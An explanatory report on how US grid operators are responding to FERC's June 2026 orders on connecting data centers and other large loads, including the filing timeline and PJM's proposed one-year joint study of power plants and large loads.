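# How US grid operators are carrying out FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting data centers and other large loads

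## How a data center gets connected to the grid

A data center usually takes its electricity from the same high-voltage grid that serves homes and factories. Developers now often plan sites that need hundreds of megawatts (MW), and connecting one that large takes years of engineering studies, contracts and construction. In most of the United States, the local utility controls part of this process and a regional grid operator controls another part. State and federal regulators oversee the rules that both follow.

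A grid operator (formally a regional transmission organization or independent system operator) runs a region's transmission system and power market but does not own the lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, oversees six of these operators: PJM, which covers all or part of thirteen states between the mid-Atlantic coast and Chicago; MISO in the Midwest and part of the South; SPP in the central plains; CAISO in California; NYISO in New York; and ISO New England. Together, the six account for nearly two-thirds of US electricity load, according to *Large Load Reform* by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist.

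On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six grid operators to defend or reform their rules for large loads ("load" is the industry's word for anything that draws power). In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of 50 MW or more, connects above 69 kilovolts, and does not share a power plant's connection to the grid.

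### From request to energization

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center in Pennsylvania, inside PJM's region. The developer requests a physical connection from the transmission owner, the utility that owns the local lines and substations, rather than from PJM. Each transmission owner has its own studies and requirements. In *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, Thomas and Matevosyan (2026) drew seven phases from the few complete procedures now in use. They found that many utilities still rely on ad hoc arrangements, so the sequence below describes good practice more than a universal rule.

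The developer first tells the utility the site, the size and the hoped-for date, and the utility explains its requirements and the likely timeline. The developer then submits a formal application with the electrical design, computer models of the equipment, a schedule for how demand will grow toward 300 MW, and a deposit. Utilities also commonly ask for evidence that the developer owns or has leased the land. Some have begun to write special rules for customers of this size. In December 2025, for example, Delmarva Power, a utility in PJM, proposed an application process for anyone expecting to need at least 50 MW. The utility decides whether to take an application forward, and the state commission, which regulates retail electric service, rules on the terms the utility may impose.

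Utility engineers then do a quick screening to check what voltage the site needs, which lines run nearby, and whether there are any obvious obstacles.

The system impact study is much harder. Engineers add the data center to a model of the grid and look for lines that would overheat, voltages that would drift out of range, and faults after which the grid would not return to stable operation. Many utilities designed their procedures for loads below 50 to 100 MW and never had to collect the data needed to study a 300 MW computing site. In comments to FERC, PJM (2025) said that stability studies alone take about six months. The system impact study produces a list of equipment to build. Some of it, such as a substation at the site, serves only the data center. The rest is network upgrades, which are new or reinforced transmission equipment that the wider grid needs to serve the new customer.

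The grid operator has limited power over local upgrades. In PJM, the transmission owner puts the upgrades into its own local plan and presents them to committees where other companies and state officials can comment. PJM then applies a "do no harm" test, which covers only whether the local projects would damage the reliability of the broader system. When several large loads, possibly together with retiring power plants or other changes, strain the grid across utility boundaries, PJM's planners may choose a regional project, which goes to PJM's board for approval. In February 2025 the board approved about $6 billion of such projects, partly because load growth had accelerated.

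Once the utility knows what it must build, it carries out a facilities study, which covers the detailed engineering of the substation, protection equipment and connecting lines. The utility and the developer then negotiate an agreement that sets the schedule, each side's share of the cost and how the site must operate. In some regions the grid operator also signs the agreement. FERC does not approve the data center itself at any of these steps. The state commission is typically involved through the utility's retail terms and, where a new line needs one, a siting permit.

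Construction is the last stage. The developer builds the data center, the utility builds the network upgrades, and either may build the connecting substation, depending on the contract. After testing comes energization, when the site first draws power. Thomas and Matevosyan reproduce a comparison in which a new data center takes about two to three years to build, while the slowest lines and power plants take about a decade. A project can therefore pass every study and still wait years before the grid can deliver its full 300 MW.

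### The connection and the service that goes with it

Before a data center can use the grid, the substation must be finished and someone must hold transmission service, which is the right to have power carried to the customer. The grid operator grants this right under its tariff, the rules, rates and standard contracts it keeps on file with FERC.

The company that supplies a data center with power usually requests transmission service for the site, rather than the data center itself. This company may be the local utility or, in states such as Pennsylvania, a competing retailer. In PJM, it most often already has network service, which lets it draw on many power plants to serve all its customers. It notifies PJM of the additional load and amends its existing agreement. PJM's Bresler (2024) told a FERC technical conference that local utilities have traditionally added load in this way once a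 year. A company without such an agreement applies to PJM for either network service or point-to-point service, which reserves capacity from one named place on the grid to another. PJM decides whether the grid has enough capacity and whether further study is necessary. FERC noted in June 2026 that PJM's tariff had no study provisions written for large loads.

The distinction affects what FERC can do. Utilities and states have long handled the physical connection of customers, while a federal tariff covers transmission service. In its order to PJM, FERC therefore asked for an application process and studies for companies seeking transmission service on behalf of large loads.

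Service can also be firm or non-firm. With firm service, planners must make sure the grid can meet the customer's demand even when the grid is strained, and operators cut that customer's power last in an emergency. Non-firm service is available only when the grid has spare capacity. If the 300 MW site needs a new line for firm service, and the line is four years away, non-firm service might let the site start earlier, provided it can shut down or run on its own generators when the operator tells it to. The availability of non-firm service depends on the region.

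The grid also needs enough generation to meet demand at the hours of greatest need, which is called resource adequacy. A new line helps only if there is spare power at the other end. Responsibility for resource adequacy differs by state. A vertically integrated utility, which owns both wires and power plants, has to build or buy enough generation for everyone in its territory, including the new data center. Pennsylvania instead required its utilities to separate generation from delivery. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the state now relies on competitive markets that PJM runs under FERC's jurisdiction, while the commission still oversees the wires companies. The utility serving the Pennsylvania site can therefore promise a substation by a certain date, but it has no power plants of its own to supply the site.

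### Why power plants queue and most data centers do not

A 300 MW power plant on the neighboring plot would go through a very different procedure. Its developer would apply to PJM and enter a formal queue. PJM groups applications into cycles and studies each group together in three rounds. After each round, the developer decides whether to continue, and deposits and milestones make it expensive to keep a project in the queue if it is not ready. An agreement follows the third round. The latest version of the process has a start date of April 2026, and PJM designed it to complete the studies within one to two years.

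The difference is partly legal. FERC regulates the connection of generators that sell power at wholesale across state lines, and it has standard procedures for them. Its authority over connecting customers is much less clear, and until recently few people had reason to test it. Demand grew slowly, in small and scattered additions, so a utility could deal with each new factory individually. Generators, however, applied in large numbers and competed for the same spare capacity on the same lines. A queue lets the operator decide which of them caused the need for an upgrade and how to divide the cost.

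Data centers now request connections in large numbers too. PJM nonetheless has no load interconnection queue, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) confirmed on September 29. It lacks a single regional list with common rules for getting on it and staying there. Individual utilities keep their own lists of requests, and some other regions keep a regional one. In Texas, whose main grid lies largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, the operator's large-load queue held more than 410 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of MW) in March 2026, and nearly 88% of the projects were data centers.

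PJM's independent market monitor proposed making large loads wait until enough generation and transmission was in place to serve them. PJM's board preferred other measures, including a faster track for new power plants and a requirement that large loads either bring their own capacity or accept curtailment. The monitor filed a complaint with FERC in November 2025, and FERC denied it, RTO Insider reported.

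PJM also had doubts about a queue, some of them hard to dismiss. It told FERC that a federal process for loads would invite years of litigation over state and federal powers, that it would need at least twelve months to set one up, and that the extra studies might slow the queue for generators, which the region also needs. It doubted that anyone could complete the studies in 60 days, a timeline then under discussion. But it conceded that a central process would make practices uniform. Thomas and Matevosyan give another reason for a queue. Developers who cannot tell how long a connection will take sometimes file several applications for one facility, and utilities then spend scarce engineering time on projects that will never be built. PJM's position has since changed. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported in November that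 PJM had proposed to study large loads and generators in a single one-year review. This is only a proposal, and the arrangement described here still applies.

### The forecast that PJM uses instead

Because PJM has no queue for large loads, it learns about planned data centers mainly through its annual load forecast. Utilities and other suppliers report the large loads they expect, and PJM decides how much of that load to count. It uses the result in transmission planning and in the market where it buys future generating capacity. For the forecast due in January 2027, PJM required utilities and other suppliers to report each project's contract status and to ask customers whether they had filed the same request elsewhere. To be included in the forecast's early years, a project needs a "firm" commitment, such as a construction contract. ("Firm" here does not refer to firm transmission service.)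 PJM discounts later projects that lack such a commitment.

It is uncertain how much of the requested load will be built. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household customers, totaled the requests for the 2026 forecast at about 60 GW of large load by 2030, up from about 33 GW in the previous year's forecast. PJM accepted far less. The forecast that FERC cited in its June order shows PJM's peak demand growing by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. For comparison, PJM's record summer peak, set in 2006, was 165 GW.

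PJM lowered its forecast in January 2026, cutting the expected peak by 4,414 MW (2.6%) for 2028 and by 875 MW for 2030. PJM (2026) attributed the lower near-term numbers to its stricter treatment of uncommitted projects and to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. It still expected the summer peak to reach about 222 GW in 2036, some 66 GW more than in 2026. That is growth of 3.6% a year, compared with 0.3% in PJM's 2021 forecast, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. Utilities have since lowered their large-load forecasts again, Howland (2026) reported in early November in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. There is little doubt that demand will grow, but the amount forecast for any given year depends heavily on which projects PJM counts as real.

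### How the rules change: sections 205 and 206

A grid operator cannot alter its tariff without FERC, and the Federal Power Act provides two main routes.

Under section 205, the operator, or a utility with the right to do so, proposes its own change. FERC accepts the filing if the new terms are just and reasonable and do not unduly discriminate between customers. The proposal need not be the best one available, and FERC cannot simply substitute a design it prefers. SPP used section 205 in October 2025 to file a special study process for large loads, which FERC accepted on January 14, 2026.

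Section 206 lets FERC act against terms already in force, either on a complaint or on its own initiative. The burden is heavier because FERC must first find that the existing tariff is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and then decide what will replace it. FERC often opens such a case with a show cause order, which tells the operator to defend its tariff or explain how it would fix it. In February 2025, FERC issued PJM a show cause order about data centers that share a power plant's connection to the grid. Ten months later, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable and directed PJM to write new terms. In June 2026, FERC was still sending parts of those terms back for further work.

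## What FERC ordered in June 2026 and what the grid operators filed

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six show cause orders, one for each grid operator, rather than a national rule. In each order, FERC preliminarily found that the operator's tariff appears to be unjust and unreasonable because it lacks clear terms for large loads. It addressed each order to the region's transmission owners as well as the operator. The preliminary findings did not change the tariffs, so developers faced the same connection procedures immediately after the orders as before.

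### How a proposed national rule became six orders

The process began on October 23, 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early outline that invites comments before anyone drafts a rule. He acted under section 403 of the law that created the Department of Energy, which lets the secretary propose rules for FERC to consider. Wright wanted FERC to standardize the procedures and contracts for connecting large loads, including loads that share a grid connection with a power plant. He also suggested that engineers study large loads and power plants together, because a data center beside a new plant might need fewer network upgrades than either project alone. The department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over large-load connections, according to the law firm White & Case.

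FERC reported that its staff reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments. Some described very rapid growth. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM, for example, forecast more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. On April 16, 2026, FERC announced that it would act by the end of June (Holland & Knight, *FERC To Act On Large-Load Interconnection Docket In June*, 2026). It agreed with Wright that reform was urgent and encouraged grid operators to propose their own changes in the meantime. FERC noted in its order that PJM had sent no such proposal by June 18.

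FERC issued six orders instead of one national rule because the regions differ so much. SPP already had a study process for large loads in its tariff, and NYISO had long run its own procedure for connecting them. PJM was rewriting its terms for co-located load, meaning customers on the power plant's side of its grid connection. Data centers had not yet arrived at scale in New England, according to ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. The law firm Willkie sees another advantage in separate orders. Its *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) compares them to earlier cases in which FERC limited litigation by fixing utilities' rate procedures one company at a time.

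Separate cases also have drawbacks. McGuireWoods noted that anyone who wanted to take part had to intervene in each docket by July 9, whereas a rulemaking does not require this. The six regions may also end up with different rules for the same kind of customer, which Wright's proposal would have avoided.

The orders did have one immediate legal effect, which was to set a date from which FERC could order refunds if it eventually finds that customers paid unjust rates. FERC must set such a date whenever it opens a section 206 case on its own initiative. It chose the earliest date the law allows, the day its notice appeared in the Federal Register.

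### What FERC asked the operators to address

FERC said its definition of a large load, with thresholds of 50 MW and 69 kilovolts, appeared reasonable, but it did not require operators to use it. Commenters had suggested thresholds between 20 and 100 MW, and FERC said each operator should choose thresholds that suit its own grid. ISO New England has proposed the same 50 MW but a lower voltage, 60 kilovolts, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). Under FERC's wording, a single site can have several connections to the grid, which makes it harder for a developer to stay below the threshold by splitting one campus among several substations.

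The suggested definition leaves out co-located load. FERC was already considering PJM's co-location rules in an older case, so it limited the new PJM order to other large loads. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), FERC also asked the other grid operators about co-location and about customers with generators behind their own meters. FERC's announcement therefore lists five areas of reform, while its PJM order has four.

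**Application and study.** Most of FERC's detail concerns how a company applies for transmission service to a large load and how engineers study the request. FERC worried that studies without written rules could miss risks to reliability, lead to disputes and recommend unnecessary network upgrades. It also worried that developers could file speculative requests at little cost. It asked PJM to explain how its tariff could be reasonable without:

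- applications at any time of year, with a nonrefundable fee;
- financial commitments or project milestones that become more demanding as a study advances;
- disclosure of any similar request pending for the same customer;
- a study deadline of 60 to 90 calendar days.

The study would end in a report listing the equipment the site needs, with a non-binding estimate of its cost and construction time. Engineers would also have to consider alternative transmission technologies in every study, including advanced conductors, devices that steer power onto less crowded lines, and line ratings that change with the weather. Suppliers told FERC that these technologies can often add capacity to existing lines within one to three years. If the engineers chose a traditional upgrade, they would have to show why the alternatives would not work, or would be no cheaper or faster. FERC stressed that it was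 not requiring anyone to install the alternatives.

The 60-to-90-day deadline may be the hardest part to meet. SPP already uses a 90-day timeline, and FERC listed PJM among the commenters that had noted or supported one. But PJM's November proposal would study power plants and large loads together, which would take a year, about four times FERC's upper limit. FERC described the deadline as reasonable "based on the record", so PJM could argue for a longer one, especially since its study would cover more.

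FERC also addressed how large sites operate once they start drawing power. Grid operators would need hourly demand forecasts and live data from each site, and a way to disconnect it remotely in an emergency, using equipment the customer pays for. FERC asked about limits on how fast a site's demand can change and about how its equipment must behave during grid faults. It wanted these duties in a standard service agreement so that the operator could enforce them.

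**Cost transparency and recovery.** A utility that builds network upgrades for a data center may recover the cost through transmission rates that many other customers pay. FERC asked PJM to justify not having a searchable public database of these upgrades and their costs. It also asked for a standard cost recovery agreement between the grid operator, the transmission owner and the company taking service for the data center. The agreement would require that company to pay the costs even if the data center never opens or uses less power than planned. Some parties have since asked FERC to clarify or reconsider its orders.

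**Service for flexible loads.** FERC calls a large load "flexible" if it is willing and able to limit the power it takes from the grid under certain conditions. A data center might do this by running its own generators or postponing some computing. An ordinary study may assume that the site draws its full 300 MW at the worst hour for the grid, and so call for a new line that a flexible customer would not need. FERC asked operators why they do not offer transmission services that reflect this flexibility, and asked that studies account for it.

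**Generation near a large load.** A new power plant may be close to a data center without sharing its grid connection. FERC calls the data center "electrically proximate" if the two affect the wider grid much as they would if both connected at the same substation. FERC gives the example of a load no more than two substations from the plant. It asked what terms should apply when a plant seeks a connection to serve an electrically proximate or co-located load.

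FERC also required each operator to report separately on how it would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads, but did not order a tariff change on this point.

### What FERC claimed and what it left to the states

FERC based the orders on its established authority over transmission service, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. It did not claim the broader authority that the Energy Department had urged.

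FERC based its argument on the Federal Power Act, which gives it authority over interstate transmission and over practices that directly affect transmission rates. When a company asks for service to a data center, engineers study whether the grid can carry the power and which network upgrades the region needs. The cost of those upgrades enters federal transmission rates. FERC therefore concluded that it has exclusive authority to make sure the study process is just and reasonable.

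FERC cited *New York v. FERC*, a 2002 case in which the Supreme Court upheld its authority over transmission sold separately to retail customers. It also cited *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, a 2016 case in which the Court approved a limit on FERC's authority that lets it regulate a practice only if the practice directly affects wholesale rates.

FERC defined the covered requests broadly to include applications for new service, requests for new points of delivery, and load growth that a utility reports under its existing network service. The last category is important in PJM, where suppliers most often add a data center to an existing network agreement. Rules that covered only new applications would have missed many of these sites.

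The states keep control over the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell power to retail customers, and the siting and construction of data centers. They also decide how to divide transmission costs among their households, businesses and large users. FERC expects its proposed cost database to help, and it invited state regulators to say what further information they need.

FERC did not settle who has authority over the physical connection, writing that it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads. This narrower claim is probably easier to defend in court than the department's, since FERC has regulated transmission service for decades. In practice, the physical connection is hard to separate from transmission service. FERC acknowledged that the same transmission owner often studies both whether a site can connect and which upgrades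 it needs, so a federal deadline for the second study may well determine how quickly the first is done. FERC said it would not change how PJM and its transmission owners divide that work.

### Existing contracts and the rest of the country

Many developers had already signed agreements or were negotiating them when FERC acted. FERC said it wanted its reforms to apply to future commercial arrangements and did not intend to disrupt existing ones. It told operators to include a reasonable transition period and to give parties time to finish agreements that are nearly complete when the operator files its new terms. Developers that signed before June should therefore be able to keep their terms. The terms for those still negotiating depend largely on the cutoff that each operator proposes and FERC accepts.

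FERC's orders cover regions with 200 million people in more than 30 states and the District of Columbia, according to a count by its staff (FERC, 2026). FERC took no action for the rest of the country, including much of the Southeast and parts of the West, where individual utilities run their own transmission systems and do not have to respond. However, it kept the docket for Wright's proposal open, and Chairman Laura Swett wrote in a concurrence that the orders do not rule out a future rulemaking. Swett also encouraged utilities outside the covered regions to file their own reforms, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*.

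### The calendar

FERC gave operators 30 days to report on resource adequacy (July 20), 45 days to request a pause (August 3) and 60 days to respond in full (August 17). The first two deadlines fell on a weekend, so they moved to the following Monday.

The grid operators filed their adequacy reports first. Climate Solutions Law (2026), a law blog that reviewed each one, described them as a preview of the substantive tariff proposals to follow. Several operators used the reports to announce other filings. According to Day Pitney, a law firm that advises the New England Power Pool, MISO planned a filing on parallel studies of large loads, and PJM planned a special purchase of generating capacity. CAISO planned to answer FERC's order through its existing large-load consultation and to file on November 16.

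In an abeyance, FERC pauses the section 206 case while the operator prepares its own tariff change. FERC had warned that it would not grant abeyances "reflexively", would limit them to 90 days, and would look on extensions with "great disfavor". An operator had to describe its planned filing and give a date for it.

On July 28, PJM and a large group of its transmission owners asked for an abeyance. PJM wanted time to fit the new rules with its unfinished co-location terms. An industrial customers' group, the power producer Constellation and an association of corporate energy buyers supported the requests. On August 14, FERC (2026) granted the full 90 days and moved PJM's response deadline to November 16. Other parties' answers to any response are due December 16.

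New York followed the same schedule. NYISO said it had been working on large loads with its members since February and needed votes from several committees and its board before it could file. Its transmission owners also wanted to coordinate with the state's utility commission on preventing cost shifting. FERC (2026) granted their requests on August 14 as well, and ISO New England received its abeyance the same day.

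### Why the operators filed under section 205

Filing under Section 205 let the operators write the new terms themselves, whereas a direct response to the show cause order would have left FERC to design any replacement. The National Law Review explained that the purpose of the abeyance was to allow for new terms that, if FERC accepts them, could resolve the problem without a ruling on the old ones. Filing also gave operators more time. According to NYISO's (2026) slides for its members, it would move the deadline from about August 17 to about November 16.

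FERC suspended the duty to respond for any operator or transmission owner that made a section 205 filing by the deadline, so that PJM, for example, would not have to defend its old tariff in one case while asking FERC to replace it in another. The section 206 cases remain paused until FERC decides what to do with them. It invited each filer to explain which preliminary findings its proposal resolves and whether FERC should end the case in full or in part. If FERC rejects a proposal or finds that it leaves a gap, it can return to the section 206 case and order changes there.

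The suspension applies only to those who filed, and transmission owners hold some filing rights separately from the grid operators. In PJM, only the transmission owners can propose regional transmission rates and rate design. Those owners told FERC they expected to file the cost recovery agreements, the rates for new services and any financial penalties for customers who exceed their contractual limits. New York's transmission owners said they would propose changes on cost recovery, either with NYISO or separately. An operator's filing may therefore answer only part of what FERC asked about its region.

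The November filings are not compliance filings in the strict sense, though people in the industry sometimes call them that. A compliance filing follows a final decision in which FERC tells a company what its tariff must contain. Willkie gives the example of Order No. 2023, FERC's national rule on connecting power plants, after which transmission providers filed tariff changes adopting FERC's prescribed language. PJM's new co-location terms, which FERC ordered in December 2025, also fit this definition.

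In June 2026 FERC strongly encouraged grid operators to make section 205 filings on large loads but did not require them. It made no final finding and did not prescribe tariff text. An operator can depart from FERC's suggestions if it can defend the result as just and reasonable, but the same commissioners have already described what they think is missing.

### Six filings, and why some reports counted five

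Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five operators on November 19. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, counted six, including NYISO, with a filing on November 16. NYISO had told FERC in August that it would answer the show cause order on that date if its members and board approved. The March 2027 filing date in NYISO's July report on resource adequacy is for a separate set of planning and market reforms, according to Day Pitney.

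SPP is the more likely omission. Gayed reports that FERC gave SPP until November 20, four days longer than the others, and that SPP made its three filings on November 18 and 19. A reporter counting responses shortly before November 18 would have found five. All six operators appear to have answered on time, although the evidence for NYISO and SPP comes only from Gayed's investment newsletter. ISO New England confirms that it filed on November 13, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) announced PJM's filing on November 16.

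MISO made two other proposals earlier in the autumn that are separate from its November filing. One would set reliability requirements for large loads (Howland, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, September 1, 2026). The other would create a 120-day joint study for loads above 200 MW and new generation in the same zone (Howland, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*, October 5, 2026). PJM also made a separate filing on November 16 about how large computing sites must behave during voltage and frequency disturbances.

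None of the November proposals is in force. The Federal Power Act requires 60 days' notice of a section 205 change unless FERC waives it, and for a filing on November 16 that period runs until January 15, 2027. Some of the new procedures would start much later. ISO New England plans to begin its application and study process on June 1, 2027, and expects to file detailed resource adequacy rules during that year. PJM's process would start in late 2027, and its first group of projects would finish in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). An operator may need its tariff text in force before a process starts so that it can prepare.

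| Grid operator | Show cause docket | What the operator filed in response, and when | Requested effective date | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | EL26-67 | One-year joint study of power plants and large loads, with new transmission services (ER27-531), November 16 | Not confirmed; process would start in late 2027 | Proposed |
| SPP | EL26-68 | Three filings on large loads (ER27-559, ER27-577 and ER27-578), November 18 and 19 | Not confirmed | Proposed |
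| NYISO | EL26-69 | Tariff changes for large loads (ER27-517), November 16 | Not confirmed | Proposed |
| MISO | EL26-70 | Tariff changes for large loads, including an application fee and upgrade payments (ER27-526), November 16 | Not confirmed | Proposed |
| CAISO | EL26-71 | Tariff changes for large loads (ER27-532), November 16 | Not confirmed | Proposed |
| ISO New England | EL26-72 | Application and study process for large loads, filed jointly with the New England Power Pool and transmission owners (ER27-484), November 13 | Not confirmed; process would start on June 1, 2027 | Proposed |

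## PJM's plan to study power plants and large loads together in one year

PJM answered FERC's questions about large loads with a proposal that would also rebuild its process for connecting power plants. Under the plan, which PJM calls Fast Energization, engineers would study new plants and new large loads as one group and finish in about a year. PJM filed the plan on November 16, 2026. FERC has not ruled on it, so the current process still applies.

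### How PJM studies power plants today

The process PJM wants to replace is itself new. FERC accepted the main rules in November 2022, and PJM began moving projects onto them in July 2023, after clearing part of a large backlog, as PJM (2025) told FERC. PJM took no new applications while it worked through the rest. When it reopened the queue in the spring of 2026, 811 projects totaling 220 GW applied, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Backlog Still Clouds New Power Outlook* notes that this is far more than the region's peak demand.

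A developer files one application and pays a study deposit of $75,000 to $400,000, depending on the project's size. PJM always keeps 10% of the deposit and refunds what remains after actual study costs, JD Supra reported. The developer also pays readiness deposits and has to prove control of the land.

PJM studies the whole group up to three times because developers keep withdrawing projects. If two plants share the cost of a $50 million line and one withdraws, the other may have to pay for the whole line or may no longer need it. Engineers have to run the models again to find out which.

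PJM describes its plan as cutting this process from two years to one. That comparison uses the longest duration for the current studies, which PJM itself estimates take one to two years. The first group to apply since the reopening is still partway through its studies, so nobody yet knows how long the current process normally takes.

A few large plants can already skip the cycle. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), issued on June 9, accepted a temporary fast track on which PJM will consider up to ten large new or expanded plants a year. In a March letter, PJM's board said it set this limit so that the fast track would not delay studies of projects already waiting (PJM, 2026). The letter also gave a minimum size of 250 MW, after an adjustment for how reliably a plant runs. The same concern about delays applies to the new plan, which would add many more than ten projects a year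 to the engineers' work.

Large loads reach PJM through its annual forecast, which follows a different calendar from its power plant studies. PJM requests the figures in July, receives them in early September, shows its preliminary decisions in October and November, and publishes the forecast in January, according to a PJM presentation (2026). A data center that signs its contract in October would normally have to wait for the following year's forecast. Meanwhile, the local utility does its own studies of the site. A power plant proposed near the data center goes through PJM's cycle on its own schedule, and no one has to model the two projects together.

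### How the plan developed

PJM showed its members a first version of the plan on July 30, six weeks after FERC's order. In *Show Cause for Large Loads Conceptual Approach*, Bielak (2026), PJM's director of interconnection planning, proposed adding requests for large-load transmission service to the study cycle that already handles power plants, privately financed transmission lines and long-term reservations of grid capacity. The cycle would shrink to a single phase of about twelve months. Engineers would look for the most efficient set of upgrades for the whole group and revise it no more than twice.

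The July version left several things open. Bielak suggested that PJM might need stricter entry requirements, a cap on the number of applications, or both. He also said PJM still had to document how much more automation it would need to finish the studies in a year.

On August 18, Bielak (2026) presented a more detailed design in *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*. It puts several quick rounds of screening before the full study, and Bielak marked the outline as subject to change. PJM held five more workshops between mid-September and late October and scheduled another for November 12. The material for PJM's *Co-Located Load Order Workshop* includes draft changes to the rules for the study cycle, to network service and to the standard contract for power plants, along with a new part of the tariff for new transmission services.

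PJM kept the main features of its August design. In its November announcement, PJM Inside Lines described a one-year process, a joint study, quick rounds of analysis at the start, and financial requirements that are stricter and come earlier than today's. It did not give the number of rounds, the length of each stage, or the size of the deposits, nor did it mention a cap on applications. The stage lengths below therefore come from the August design, and the tariff text that PJM filed may differ.

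### The process, stage by stage

Before a cycle opens, developers would submit their land documents and technical data, and software would check them. Developers would then correct any errors or, if they thought the software was wrong, raise the matter with PJM's staff. This might resolve a complaint that Geenex Solar, a developer, made to PJM in the summer about slow reviews of minor points such as the wording of leases. Bielak listed data describing generators and the equipment that links them to the grid, but no equivalent data for data centers.

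The cycle would then begin with about three months of screening, which Bielak called "winnowing". PJM would divide this period into three to five rounds of two to three weeks each. In each round, PJM would run simplified reliability tests on every project in the group, and software would estimate which upgrades each project needs, what they would cost and how long they would take to build. The developer would then either withdraw the project or put up financial security against a larger percentage of the estimated cost.

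By the end of the last round, everyone still in the group would have posted security for 100% of their estimated upgrade costs, and PJM would give each of them a provisional agreement.

The full study would take about eight months. PJM and the transmission owners would run the tests that they cannot simplify, including tests of whether the grid stays stable after a fault and whether circuit breakers can interrupt the largest possible fault current. Each transmission owner would also apply its own criteria. For each problem found, the transmission owner would design a solution and estimate its cost and construction time, and PJM would check that the solution works and is the right size.

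PJM would negotiate the detailed terms of the agreements during the study, then spend the final month completing them. The completed agreements would list the upgrades with updated costs and dates.

PJM would save most of the time at the beginning of the process. Bielak compared the eight-month study to the third phase of the current cycle, so PJM would in effect replace the first two phases with three months of mostly automated screening. The advertised year excludes the checks before the cycle opens and any wait for the next cycle to start. A developer who has just missed a cycle could therefore wait well over a year between finishing an application and signing an agreement.

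### What one developer might have to deposit

For example, a 300 MW gas plant might enter a cycle with four screening rounds. The numbers here are invented, because PJM has announced only that the percentage would rise to 100%.

| Round | Estimated upgrade cost | Share the developer must secure | Added this round | Total at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | 10% | $4 million | $4 million |
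| 2 | $30 million | 30% | $5 million | $9 million |
| 3 | $35 million | 60% | $12 million | $21 million |
| 4 | $35 million | 100% | $14 million | $35 million |

After the first round, several weaker projects withdraw instead of posting security. The plant no longer needs one of its upgrades, and its cost estimate falls by $10 million. After the second round, a neighboring project that would have shared the cost of a transformer also withdraws, and the plant's estimate rises by $5 million.

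The developer could leave after the third estimate and lose at most $9 million. Bielak did not explain how much of the security PJM would keep in that case. A developer that stays to the end has $35 million at risk about three months into the cycle.

At that point, the engineers have not yet run the stability tests. Suppose they later find a problem that raises the cost to $50 million. Under the current process, the developer makes its last decision after the third study, when it has fuller results. Under the August design, it would already have posted full security against the lower estimate. Bielak's outline did not cover the terms that would determine how much protection the developer has against the extra $15 million.

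Large loads would also face early financial requirements. PJM has not announced whether the percentages would be the same for data centers as for power plants, which one developer asked about in August. The requirements may also have less effect on data centers than on power plants. A 300 MW data center costs billions of dollars to build, so a well-funded company might post $35 million for a site it has not fully committed to, while a small solar developer could not.

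### Why a joint study could avoid duplicate upgrades

Suppose the gas plant and a 300 MW data center are both proposed in an area whose lines have room for another 200 MW in either direction. Engineers who study only the plant see 300 MW flowing out, and engineers who study only the data center see 300 MW flowing in. Each team recommends a new line, so the area could end up with two if neither team knows about the other project. In a joint model, the data center uses most of the plant's output, so the existing lines carry very little of it.

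The joint study would not always remove the need for a line. When the plant shuts down for repairs, a data center with firm service must still get its full 300 MW from elsewhere. The area therefore needs a line sized for those outages. The plant can use the same line when the data center is not running, so the area needs only one line instead of the two recommended in the separate studies.

How much money a joint study saves depends on where the load and generation are. In *FERC Orders on Large Loads and Co-Location*, the consultants Levitt and Mohan (2026) described savings for new load right next to new generation, where the grid needs fewer upgrades. A data center in northern Virginia and a wind farm in Illinois would share few lines, so studying them together would change little for either. PJM did not estimate the savings in its announcement.

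PJM also expects the joint study to make costs easier to see. PJM currently handles transmission service for large loads in several processes, so state regulators have trouble working out the total cost of the upgrades that data centers require. The new process would identify those upgrades in one place, but it would not determine who pays for them.

Clearway Energy Group, which develops wind, solar and storage projects, agrees that studying load and generation together has "significant benefits". But in comments PJM (2026) collected after the July workshop, it said that adding load requests to the queue is not enough to obtain them. Clearway wants PJM to merge the queue with its regional transmission plan, in which engineers look years ahead and choose projects for the whole system. It credited such planning with recently saving $8.7 billion in PJM. It recommended SPP's process, which combines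 the queue with regional planning and charges developers an entry fee. PJM presents Fast Energization as a way to coordinate the queue and the regional plan more closely, but they would remain separate.

### What the plan leaves alone

A data center developer would still apply to the local transmission owner for a physical connection. Bielak said in August that PJM would not change that process and that its proposal covered only the transmission service needed to supply the site reliably. The two reviews would have to be coordinated because the same utility engineers would work on both. Finishing PJM's study in twelve months would not connect a data center sooner if its utility needed eighteen months to design the substation.

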